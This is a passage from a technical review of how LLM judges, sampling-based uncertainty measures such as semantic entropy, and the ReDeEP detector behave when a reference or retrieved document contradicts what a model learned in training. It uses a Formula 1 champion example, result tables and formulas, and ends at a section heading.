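- A plausible swap puts in a mistake that a person might make, such as "glaciers" for "volcanoes" as what makes up Iceland. GPT-5 wrote these, and the researchers kept only those that none of the thirteen judges endorsed as correct.

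For each original reference and each random swap, GPT-4o then wrote a matching answer in full sentences. GPT-5 did the same for the plausible swaps. This gives four pairings of reference and answer. Suppose the question, asked in mid-2025, is who the reigning Formula 1 drivers' champion is. The original reference is Max Verstappen, and a plausible swap is his rival Lando Norris. The last column shows the verdicts of a judge that ignores the reference and relies on having learned that Verstappen is champion.

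| Reference | Answer to grade | Verdict by the reference | Verdict from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verstappen | Verstappen | correct | correct |
| Verstappen | Norris | incorrect | incorrect |
| Norris | Norris | correct | incorrect |
| Norris | Verstappen | incorrect | correct |

With the original reference, a judge gives the same verdicts whether it relies on the reference or on what it learned in training. Swapping the reference makes it possible to tell which one the judge used, because every verdict based on training is then wrong.

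The study summarises this as a gap in accuracy. Write $r^o$ and $r^s$ for the original and swapped references, $c^o$ and $c^s$ for the answers that match them, and $A(r,c)$ for the share of verdicts in a pairing that are correct by the reference. Then

$$\text{Gap} = \frac{A(r^o,c^o)+A(r^o,c^s)}{2}-\frac{A(r^s,c^o)+A(r^s,c^s)}{2}.$$

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0, and one that grades only from memory has a gap of 100 points if its memory is correct.

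The largest gaps came from random swaps on SciQ. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2%, which is worse than random guessing. GPT-4o's fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Qwen-3-30B's from 98.6% to 49.3%. The version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons at length before answering did much better, falling from about 99% to 85%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 95.3%.

### Two ways to score 50%

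Judges with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes. A judge that rejects every answer when the reference contradicts what it learned scores 50% on swapped references, because half the answers should be rejected. It would raise false alarms on correct updates. A judge that accepts any answer matching either the reference or what it learned also scores 50%, but it would accept outdated answers and raise no false alarms on correct updates.

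The study's appendix gives accuracy for each pairing. Here are the results with swapped references, in percent, for eight of the judges.

| Judge | SciQ, random swap: accepts matching answer | SciQ, random swap: rejects original answer | FreshQA, plausible swap: accepts matching answer | FreshQA, plausible swap: rejects original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 99.3 |
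| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7 | 83.9 | 98.5 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3 | 42.1 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 81.2 | 90.3 | 94.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1 | 23.1 | 99.8 | 87.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 92.7 | 24.0 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 94.4 | 74.6 | 99.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

On the SciQ random swaps, GPT-4o behaved almost like a judge that rejects everything. It failed to accept 86% of the answers that agreed with the reference, and it also rejected most of the original answers, which contradicted the reference. The small thinking model accepted nearly all the matching answers, but it also accepted 76% of the original ones. Its average on these questions (58.3%) is not much better than GPT-4o's, but it would raise far fewer false alarms as a hallucination detector.

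Plausible swaps affected the judges much less. On FreshQA, eleven of the thirteen judges accepted at least 97% of the matching answers. The exceptions were GPT-4.1, which accepted about 90%, and GPT-4o, a popular judge, which accepted about 80%. GPT-4o wrongly rejected about 3% of the matching answers on these questions with the original references and 20% with the swapped ones. On the science questions in SciQ, it wrongly rejected about 40% with plausible swaps.

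### A fundamental limitation?

The GPT-5 results are strong evidence against the study's claim that the failure is a fundamental limitation of using language models as judges. GPT-5's largest gap on SciQ was 2.3 points, and across all four datasets it accepted at least 98.5% of the answers that matched a swapped reference. If one ordinary commercial model can do the task almost perfectly, the limitation is specific to certain models.

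The two versions of Qwen-3-30B are probably the most useful comparison, because they share the same size and family. The version trained to reason at length had a SciQ gap of 14 or 15 points, compared with about 49 for the other. The difference on SciQ was smaller for the 4-billion-parameter pair, at 40.0 with the training and 44.3 without it, although on FreshQA the gaps were 10.5 and 23.2. Size alone didn't help much. Among judges without this training, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 did worse on SciQ than the 7-billion-parameter one.

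The newest model in the study was GPT-5, released in August 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the swaps on its successors, so we don't know whether they behave as well. The nearest recent work concerns opinions. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed cases in which judges misrated persuasive arguments and attributed 88% of these errors to judges inflating ratings in line with their own beliefs. It found the same bias when judges graded essays and debates. Those tasks have no reference answer, but the results suggest that belief affects judging well beyond quiz questions.

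### Is belief the cause?

Swapped references are strange texts, so a judge might fail on them for reasons unrelated to what it learned. The study gives three pieces of evidence that the failures come from what the judge already believes.

For the first, the researchers collected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and swapped in the judge's answer as the reference. For example, when GPT-4o gave "secularism" as the word for the separation of church and state, "secularism" replaced "separationism". The gap nearly disappeared, even though the new references were still wrong by the dataset's standard, so a wrong reference alone doesn't cause the gap.

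This evidence is good but not conclusive. In this condition the original reference contradicts the judge, so a judge with firm beliefs should do worse with the original and have a clearly negative gap. A gap near zero suggests that the judges held these answers only weakly. The judges had, after all, got these questions wrong by the dataset's standard, often because of small differences in wording.

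The second piece of evidence is that replacing a person with a celebrity widened the gap for every judge far more than replacing them with someone obscure. One reference named Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man (it was John Hurt), and another named the little-known Jeong Ji-u as the father of Ramkarpal Singh. A model has learned a great deal about Johnson, none of which fits the role. But using a celebrity also makes the reference more absurd, so the wider gap could come from a strong belief about the right answer or from a strong sense that the substitute is ridiculous.

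Third, the gap was small for FreshQA questions with fast-changing answers and larger for stable facts. The researchers suggest that models hold weaker beliefs about things that change often and so defer to the reference. This comparison is observational, since the groups of questions differ in other ways, but it fits the other two results. Correct updates are most frequent for facts such as who holds an office or a record, and judges seem fairly willing to accept a new reference for these. Updates are riskier when they overturn a fact that stood for decades, such as China having the largest population.

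### Telling the judge to follow the reference

To reduce the gap, the study tried four prompts on GPT-4o. One told the judge that the reference may differ from what it knows and that it must follow the reference anyway. The table shows the gap in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
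| Explicit order to follow the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
| Chain of thought | 66.2 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Chain of thought, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 | 39.6 | 1.9 |

The explicit instruction helped in every column, but most of the gap remained. Worked examples helped little, even though they showed the judge how to grade by a false reference. One example marked "Joyce John II" correct as the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup because the reference named him.

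Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, had opposite effects on the two kinds of swap. On SciQ it widened the random-swap gap from 48.7 to 66.2 points but narrowed the plausible-swap gap from 22.0 to 17.8. The researchers read 50 random-swap cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge explicitly overrode the reference. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer repeated it and that the right answer was Shere Khan, and then marked the answer incorrect. Because the researchers chose only cases where reasoning had done harm, the sample doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

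Even with random swaps, chain of thought didn't always do harm. On PopQA, it reduced the gap from 27.1 to 15.7 points. One possible explanation is that writing out the reasoning makes the model recall the fact it learned, so it rejects an absurd reference but still follows its instructions when the reference is believable. This wouldn't explain why the thinking versions of Qwen also improved on random swaps, so training a model to reason evidently has a different effect from asking it to reason.

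GPT-4o also had a gap of 74.3 points on SciQ random swaps with an older grading prompt, so the wording of the standard prompt did not cause the failure.

According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), weaker judges accept more wrong answers when they see the reasoning behind them, while stronger judges are more selective. A weak judge might therefore accept a correct answer that explains how a fact changed, but it might also accept a wrong answer that is fluently defended.

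### False references and true updates

The main objection to applying these results to correct updates is that the swapped references are false. Bing Russell is not Mowgli's enemy, so a judge that rejects this answer is factually correct even though it fails its task. The study shows that judges fail to follow a reference when it contradicts what they learned, but it is an inference that they would do the same with a true update.

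The Formula 1 example shows why the inference is reasonable. Lando Norris won the drivers' title in December 2025, which made his name the correct reference for the question about the reigning champion. For a judge trained before then, the reference, the answer and what it learned in training would all be the same as when the name was a false swap, so its verdict should be the same too.

However, this argument supports using the plausible swaps as a guide, not the random ones. A new champion is normally a leading driver and a new president a politician, so true updates rarely look like random swaps such as "Bing Russell". The headline figures for SciQ therefore probably overstate the danger for most updates. The FreshQA figures for plausible swaps are a better starting point, with false-alarm rates of around 20% for GPT-4o, 10% for GPT-4.1 and 3% or less for the rest. Even these are rough,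 because real news, such as the capture of a sitting president by foreign troops, can be less believable than an invented mistake.

Evidence from real updates is limited but fairly reassuring. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests whether AI agents notice recent deaths and changes of office, all of which happened after the tested models' reported cutoffs, and uses an LLM judge to grade their responses. One of the researchers relabelled 800 responses by the same criteria, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and disagreed with the judge on six. Of the 400 responses the judge had rejected, the researcher marked only four correct. This is evidence about disbelief only if the judge's own training also ended before the events, because a reference reporting a death would not contradict a judge that had already learned of it.

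When Pęzik and colleagues built their test of training cutoffs, they worried about the opposite error, in which a judge accepts an outdated answer against a newer reference. The reference for one question gives 21 March 2025 as the date of George Foreman's death. A model that replies that Foreman is still alive could get a high score, they note, because the reply sounds reasonable given what the model learned. For one model, 20 of the 252 answers to questions after its cutoff received the top score. They attribute these to lucky guesses or grading errors, so at most 8% of the 252 answers received full marks by mistake.

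A judge is sometimes right to override its reference. Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges references that experts had edited to contain a mistake. The judges mostly followed these references and marked correct answers as wrong, which lowered the average kappa to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference. In a few cases, a judge identified the mistake, overruled the reference and graded the answer correctly. In a similar case in *Locomo-Plus* (2026), two human graders followed a reference that gave the wrong weekday, while the LLM judge checked the dialogue and accepted the right one.

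Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. If an outdated reference names China as the most populous country, a judge that has learned that India has overtaken it can accept the correct answer by ignoring the reference. But if the reference is current and the judge's knowledge is outdated, ignoring the reference leads the judge to flag a correct answer as a hallucination. Telling judges to follow the reference strictly would prevent that false alarm, but it would also make the better-informed judge reject the correct answer about India.

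## Sampling consistency and semantic entropy when context and memory disagree

A sampling detector treats disagreement among a model's repeated answers as a warning, so it needs neither a judge nor a reference. When information is new, it can miss an outdated answer that the model gives every time, and it can flag a correct new answer because the model sometimes gives the old one instead.

### From repeated answers to a score

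SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, applies the idea to long answers. It takes one answer as the text to check, samples $N$ more answers $r_1,\dots,r_N$ to the same prompt, and scores each sentence $s$ by how strongly the samples contradict it. In one version, a classifier estimates the probability of a contradiction and the score is the average:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction}\mid s, r_n).$$

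Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in the same year, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it as a hallucination detector in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) traces the method to two principles: a wide spread of answers suggests that the model lacks knowledge, and the spread should be measured across meanings rather than wordings. The procedure has three steps.

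1. Sample $K$ answers, often ten, with enough randomness that the model can give different ones.
2. Group answers with the same meaning. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, compares the answers in both directions. Two answers share a group only if each entails the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

With $|C_k|$ answers in group $k$ and $M$ groups, the version in *HalluScan* (2026) is

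$$p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k.$$

*SEReDeEP* (2025) calls this discrete semantic entropy because it only counts answers. The original version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, which requires access to those probabilities.

### Ten answers about a champion

This example reuses the Formula 1 question, asked in January 2026 of a model whose training ended while Verstappen was champion. The correct answer is now Norris. The table gives the entropy of ten samples in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

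| Prompt and response | "Norris" | "Verstappen" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Correct document, mostly ignored | 2 | 8 | 0.500 |
| Correct document, partly adopted | 6 | 4 | 0.673 |
| Correct document, mostly adopted | 9 | 1 | 0.325 |
| Correct document, fully adopted | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Without a document, the model is wrong ten times out of ten and the entropy is zero, so the stale error passes. With six new answers and four old ones, the entropy is

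$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673,$$

which is close to the maximum for two answers, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The model's most frequent answer is now correct, but it looks far more suspect than the unanimous error did. If the model adopts the new answer in all ten samples, the entropy goes back to zero.

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples, and a correction causes disagreement when the model follows it in some samples but not others. The measure also does not depend on which answer is in the majority, so six samples answering Verstappen and four answering Norris would give 0.673, the same as the reverse split.

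Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They set aside errors that a model makes consistently because of its training data, and a stale answer is an error of this kind. Someone who uses the method as a general hallucination detector, and takes low entropy to mean "probably true", can therefore accept a stale answer as correct.

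Whether the partly adopted correction gets flagged depends on the threshold. Ten samples with ten different meanings have an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$, and *HalluScan* divides by this value to get a score between 0 and 1. The six-to-four split scores only 0.29, and the maximum for two answers is about 0.30. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss the correction, along with every case in which the samples are evenly split between two answers. In practice, a threshold low enough to flag the even splits would also flag the correction.

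The number of samples matters too. If a model would answer "Norris" 60% of the time, three samples have a 28% chance of all agreeing by luck, compared with about 0.6% for ten. Each extra sample takes more compute, however. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reports a Bayesian estimator that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, but it still can't detect an error through disagreement if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

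### Comparison samples drawn without the document

In the example, every sample came from a prompt that contained the document. A checking service might not have the document, because it may receive only a question and a finished answer, or may leave out long documents to save money.

This makes a SelfCheckGPT-type score much worse. All ten comparison samples now give "Verstappen" and so contradict "Norris", which scores 1, the highest possible, even though the model fully adopted that answer when it had the document. "Verstappen" scores 0. With the document in every prompt, "Norris" would score 0.4 and "Verstappen" 0.6 in the six-to-four case, which at least puts them in the right order.

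Semantic entropy fails differently here because it depends only on the samples, not on the answer being tested. Ten samples of "Verstappen" have zero entropy, so both answers would pass.

Samples drawn without the document are still useful, because their agreement or scatter helps to tell a correct update from an unfamiliar truth. A plain contradiction score loses this information and comes out near 1 in both cases. (A later section covers scores that separate the influence of the document from that of memory.)

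### Five conditions for a sensible score

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) gives five conditions, called axioms, for how a model's uncertainty should change when a document is added to the prompt. Each axiom compares the model's uncertainty about the answer it gives without a document with its uncertainty about the answer it gives with one.

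| Axiom | Answer | Document | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | stays the same | supports it | fall |
| 2. Negatively consistent | stays the same | contradicts it | rise |
| 3. Positively changed | changes | contradicts the old one, supports the new one | fall |
| 4. Negatively changed | changes | supports the old one, contradicts the new one | rise |
| 5. Neutrally consistent | stays the same | has nothing to do with it | stay about the same |

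Axiom 3 covers the adopted correction. In the paper's example, a model first names Wembley as Manchester United's stadium, then reads a document that names Old Trafford and changes its answer. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers without and with document $c$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty, the axiom requires

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{M}(q), r_1) > \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{M}(q,c), r_2).$$

The axioms rest on the assumptions that the document is factually correct and contains no contradictory information about the question. An answer is then true if the document supports it and false if the document contradicts it. Soudani and colleagues derive axioms 3 and 4 from this and the premise that a false answer should always get a higher uncertainty than a true one. They base the other three axioms on intuition.

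Discrete semantic entropy cannot meet axiom 3 in the Formula 1 example. The uncertainty was already zero when the model answered "Verstappen", so it cannot fall even if the model then answers "Norris" every time. The more consistently a model gives an outdated answer, the harder the axiom is to satisfy. This is arguably a fault in the axiom as well as in the method, since a user doesn't need the uncertainty to fall, only for the corrected answer to have a lower uncertainty score than most wrong answers.

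### How the methods did

Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty methods on Llama-2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, using about 3,000 questions from each of the NQ-open, TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. Each model gave ten samples per question, and its most likely answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the stored answer. The documents came from ordinary search methods, including the neural retriever Contriever. The researchers also tried documents chosen as relevant and others picked at random. Their main test used the stored answers to decide which axiom applied to each question. For example, axiom 3 applied when a model's answer changed from wrong to right.

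On average, every method met axiom 3 on both models and all three datasets. Semantic entropy met it in 85–95% of individual cases with Contriever. The Llama-2 averages without and with the retrieved document are below.

| Answer | NQ-open | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 4.76 → 3.91 | 3.66 → 3.42 | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| Stayed wrong | 5.52 → 4.85 | 4.67 → 4.29 | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| Wrong to right | 5.46 → 3.59 | 4.97 → 3.47 | 5.09 → 3.01 |
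| Right to wrong | 4.90 → 4.44 | 4.16 → 4.27 | 4.19 → 3.41 |

(These values use a formula based on the model's probabilities, so they are not comparable with 0.673.)

With the document in the prompt, answers that changed from wrong to right had the lowest average uncertainty of the four groups on two datasets and nearly the lowest on TriviaQA. This seems encouraging for corrections, because the averages would be higher if models usually adopted them only partly.

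But most of these questions were probably not correct updates. Another of the seven methods, EigV, roughly counts distinct answers. It equals 1 when all the samples agree and 2 when they form two separate groups. For wrong-to-right questions on PopQA, it fell from 4.73 to 1.11, so before reading the document Llama-2 typically gave four or five different answers in ten samples. It had no settled belief for the document to overturn, which makes these unfamiliar truths. The results support the claim that a good document makes a model's answers consistent when it had been guessing. They are much weaker evidence about a model that gave the same outdated answer in every sample, and Soudani and colleagues did not split the cases by how firmly the model had held its wrong answer. One would expect to find the correct updates among the 5–15% of cases in which semantic entropy didn't fall.

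The results for axiom 2 are more worrying. This axiom covers questions on which the model kept a wrong answer although the document contradicted it, so the model's uncertainty should have gone up. Instead, its samples agreed more than before. Average semantic entropy fell on all three datasets, and only about a third of individual cases met the axiom. EigV met it in 7% of cases on PopQA, where its average fell from 2.09 to 1.27. These stale errors are the ones a user would most want to catch, but they were not the typical response to a document. The percentages imply only about 73 such questions on PopQA, compared with about 520 that went from wrong to right.

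Axiom 4 also failed in most cases. One exception was predictive entropy on TriviaQA. This measure, which uses the model's probabilities without grouping answers by meaning, rose from 0.89 to 1.36 when Llama-2 switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

For axiom 5, no method kept its score steady on all three datasets with either model. The test was lenient because a method passed whenever the change was not statistically significant. One method passed on PopQA with Mistral even though its average rose from 0.06 to 0.36.

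This is partly because almost any added text can make samples agree. With a randomly chosen document in the prompt, Mistral's average EigV on PopQA fell from 4.18 to 1.08, the same value as with a relevant document. On TriviaQA, however, random documents raised predictive entropy for both models, so Soudani and colleagues' conclusion that any context lowers uncertainty is too strong. Still, on PopQA, low entropy after retrieval may show only that the prompt contained a document.

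### Adjusting the score

Soudani and colleagues then used the axioms to build a correction. They multiply a method's uncertainty by a factor that depends on how the document relates to the two answers:

$$\alpha = k_1\,\mathcal{E}(r_1,r_2) + k_2\,\mathcal{R}(c,q,r_1) + k_3\,\mathcal{R}(c,q,r_2),$$

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{cal}} = (k_4-\alpha)\,\mathcal{U}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures whether the two answers mean the same thing, and $\mathcal{R}$ measures how well the document supports an answer. The best version computed $\mathcal{R}$ with MiniCheck, a small model trained to check sentences against a document. A search on validation questions set that version's coefficients at $k_1=0.05$, $k_2=0.05$, $k_3=0.90$ and $k_4=1.20$.

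Suppose the document fully supports "Norris" and not "Verstappen". The answer "Norris" then gets a factor of $1.20-0.90=0.30$. If the model still answers "Verstappen", the two answers are the same and the factor is $1.20-0.05=1.15$. For the ten samples in the first example, the factor of 0.30 would lower the score of the partly adopted correction from 0.673 to about 0.20. Nearly all of the adjustment comes from $k_3$, so the adjusted score largely measures faithfulness to the document.

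The gains are in AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer (0.5 is chance). The table compares the original methods with the MiniCheck version, using documents retrieved by Contriever.

| Model and method | NQ-open | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, semantic entropy | 0.67 → 0.76 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
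| Llama-2, EigV | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.62 → 0.72 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.70 |
| Mistral, EigV | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.70 |

The improvement is substantial for Llama-2 and smaller for Mistral, where semantic entropy got slightly worse on TriviaQA. Soudani and colleagues note that the AUROC rises as more cases meet the axioms, and they take this as support for the axioms. The support is weak because they chose the coefficients to improve both the AUROC and the number of cases that meet the axioms.

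With the MiniCheck version, the share of cases in which Llama-2's semantic entropy satisfied Axiom 2 rose from 36% to 50% on TriviaQA, but stayed at 32% on PopQA and fell from 34% to 33% on NQ-open. A factor of 1.15 is too small in many cases. On PopQA, the average entropy for answers that stayed wrong had fallen from 4.10 to 3.38, and multiplying by 1.15 raises it only to 3.89, still below the original 4.10. The problem is worse for discrete entropy, which is zero when every sample gives the same stale answer, so no multiplier can raise it.

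### When the document is wrong

The adjustment depends on the document being true. Suppose a fabricated article names Oscar Piastri as champion and the model gives that answer in six of ten samples. The document supports the false answer, so the factor is 0.30 and the answer looks much safer than before. If a better-informed model keeps answering "Norris" despite the article, the factor is 1.15 and its correct answer looks more suspect. Both changes would count as improvements under the axioms.

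Unadjusted entropy has a similar weakness. Ten samples that repeat a fabrication have zero entropy, just like ten that repeat a correct update.

The second assumption, that the document doesn't contradict itself, may fail even more often for facts that change. A search for the Formula 1 champion can return a page from 2024 alongside one from December 2025. Both were true when written, but putting both in the prompt makes the sampled answers more likely to split, which semantic entropy penalises. *Conflicts in Texts* reports that earlier studies disagree about what models do next, with some finding that models stick to memory and others that they follow the retrieved text.

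Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Accommodate Knowledge Conflicts in Retrieval-augmented LLMs*, offer a theory that would fit both. They argue that a model's uncertainty is low when either memory or the document clearly dominates, and peaks when neither does. This is the pattern in the ten-sample table. Their derivation is loose (it makes a probability proportional to a difference that can be negative), so the theory is better read as a description than a proof. They recommend accepting a document if the model's uncertainty keeps falling as it processes the text, and rejecting it if there is no clear trend. This seems risky for correct updates, because a true document that overturns a firm belief may raise uncertainty at first, while a fabrication on a subject the model knows nothing about may lower it smoothly.

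### Conflicts inside memory

A model's memory can also hold several conflicting answers, instead of a single old one, if the training data includes texts from different years or from people who disagree. *DYNAMICQA* tested in 2024 whether semantic entropy reveals such conflicts.

Its dataset has 2,500 questions about facts that never changed, 2,495 about facts that changed over time, and 694 about disputed ones. The researchers couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they used the number of edits to a fact's entry in Wikidata, a public database, as a stand-in for how often the fact had changed. For disputed facts, they counted how often Wikipedia editors had reversed one another. Three 7-billion-parameter models answered with and without a passage from Wikipedia. In some passages, the researchers replaced the answer with a similar one, so that the passage would contain a claim the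 model had not learned.

Without a passage, semantic entropy was not consistently higher for changing facts than for unchanging ones, though it should have been if it measured conflict inside memory. It was slightly higher for Mistral (11.74 against 11.49) and Qwen2 (11.09 against 10.43), but lower for Llama-2 (17.35 against 17.71). Adding a passage lowered all three models' entropy on changing facts. On unchanging facts, it lowered Llama-2's but raised Mistral's and Qwen2's by only about 2%. The researchers suggest that entropy rose because the passage introduced a competing answer where there had been none, which is the effect in the ten-sample example.

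Entropy also failed to predict which answers a passage would change. On the changing facts, the correlation between Llama-2's entropy before it saw the passage and the passage's effect on its answers was 0.003. The number of edits had a stronger correlation, at −0.27. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer in 78% of cases for unchanging facts and 61% for changing ones, and the other two models showed the same pattern.

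That is the reverse of what the swapped-reference study found for LLM judges, which deferred more readily to a new reference when a fact changed often. The two results may not conflict. *DYNAMICQA* drew these questions from a collection mostly about obscure entities, and without a passage the models answered only 7–13% of them correctly. Many of the "conflicts inside memory" may therefore have been gaps in the models' knowledge. Editors also change database entries for reasons other than a change in the world. Still, a correlation of 0.003 is no evidence that entropy can identify the questions on which a model will resist correction. A keynote paper by one of the same research groups, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), likewise calls for new measures of conflict inside memory.

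### Newer models and mixed evidence

The models in these experiments are old and small. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) tested semantic entropy on somewhat newer models, with five retrieved passages per question. Its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 across three models and six datasets. It did particularly badly, at 0.58–0.61, on a dataset that includes questions about things that don't exist, where a model can consistently invent the same kind of answer. Most methods based on the model's probabilities performed noticeably worse on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 than on the 9-billion one, which Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata attribute to the larger model being more confident. If so, larger models may also give their outdated answers more consistently.

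Their alternative doesn't sample several answers. They train a small model to predict, for each passage, whether the answering model would get the question right with that passage and whether the passage would support its answer. The confidence in an answer is the score of the most useful passage. This method reached 0.80–0.82 on the dataset with nonexistent things. In principle it suits corrections, since a passage that overturns an old belief would count as useful. But the training labels come from stored answers, and if those are out of date, the small model learns to score passages with the new fact as useless.

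Other recent work uses conflict itself as a test of confidence. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) examines how the order of correct and misleading passages in a prompt affects the reliability of a model's confidence on biomedical questions. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, perturb the individual steps of a system that searches and reasons several times, so that disagreement can come from the search as well as from the model. *NOVA* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence in words, observes that most research on knowledge conflicts tries to pick the right side and neglects how confident the model should be. However, *NOVA* does not distinguish documents that are false from documents that are newer than the model.

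## Detectors that measure whether an answer came from the context or from memory

If a model reads a document and then gives ten identical answers, their semantic entropy is zero whether the model took the answer from the document or from its weights. Some detectors built for RAG try to tell these two sources apart. The best known treats heavy reliance on memory as a warning sign. This makes sense when the document is right and the model's knowledge is out of date, but it also flags correct answers from memory when the document is wrong.

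### ReDeEP's two scores

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) built a detector for answers that contradict a retrieved document or make claims it doesn't support. They assume that the document is accurate and relevant.

ReDeEP estimates reliance on the document from the model's attention heads and reliance on memory from its feed-forward networks (FFNs), because the two components do different jobs. Text passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a running vector for every token (a word or part of a word). Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the document. An FFN then transforms the result, and earlier research suggests that FFNs store much of what a model learned in training.

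The external context score covers the document. For each new token $n$ and each head $h$ in layer $l$, ReDeEP finds the set $I$ of document tokens that receive the most attention from that head (the top 10%). It averages their last-layer vectors $x_j^L$ and measures the cosine similarity between this average and the vector of the new token:

$$E_n^{l,h} = \frac{e\cdot x_n^L}{\|e\|\,\|x_n^L\|}, \qquad e=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j\in I} x_j^L.$$

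The parametric knowledge score covers memory. It uses the logit lens, a technique that turns a vector from the middle of the model into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. ReDeEP computes these probabilities $q$ just before and just after the FFN and measures how far apart they are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when the two distributions are identical:

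$$P_n^{l} = \text{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\text{mid},l})\,\|\,q(x_n^{l})\big).$$

The hallucination score of an answer $r$ adds up the memory scores, subtracts the context scores and averages over the tokens:

$$H(r)=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t\in r}\Big(\alpha\sum_{l\in F}P_t^{l}-\beta\sum_{(l,h)\in A}E_t^{l,h}\Big), \qquad \alpha,\beta>0.$$

Here $F$ is a set of FFNs, mostly in later layers, whose scores correlate with hallucination, and $A$ is a set of "copying heads", which tend to reproduce the tokens they attend to. A second version works on chunks of text, using a separate embedding model to compare each chunk of the answer with the part of the document that received the most attention.

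The memory score measures how much an FFN changes the prediction but not in which direction. Suppose that after the attention step, a model assigns equal probability to "Norris" and "Verstappen" as the reigning Formula 1 champion, and the FFN shifts the split to 80–20. The divergence is 0.051 nats whichever name gains. An FFN that moves the prediction toward the corrected answer therefore raises the score as much as one that moves it toward the outdated answer.

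### How well the scores work

Sun and colleagues first studied Llama2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a hand-labelled collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average context score was higher on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. FFNs in later layers had higher memory scores on hallucinated answers. Adding noise to the copying heads, or amplifying the selected FFNs tenfold, disrupted the model's prediction of truthful answers more than doing the same to neighbouring heads or FFNs. This is decent evidence that the selected heads and FFNs matter for using a document.

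They also checked where the model lost the information. In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases they examined, GPT-4o judged that the heads had attended to the right part of the document. The model lost the information later in those cases, so a stale answer doesn't show that it overlooked the correction.

The table gives AUROC for the token and chunk versions. Dolly (AC) is a set of question-answering, summarization and extraction tasks with accurate documents.

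| Model | RAGTruth, token | RAGTruth, chunk | Dolly (AC), token | Dolly (AC), chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The best competing methods reached 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71 on RAGTruth, so the improvement there is modest. Most of ReDeEP's performance comes from the context score. Adding the memory score raised AUROC by at most 0.02 in the token version on RAGTruth and by 0.04 to 0.10 in the chunk version.

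Sun and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model and dataset, using one to eleven heads and one to thirty FFNs, so which FFNs count as "Knowledge FFNs" varies. More importantly for updates, $\alpha$ is positive because the documents in their data were right. In a collection full of wrong documents, reliance on memory might well predict correct answers.

### SEReDeEP's changes

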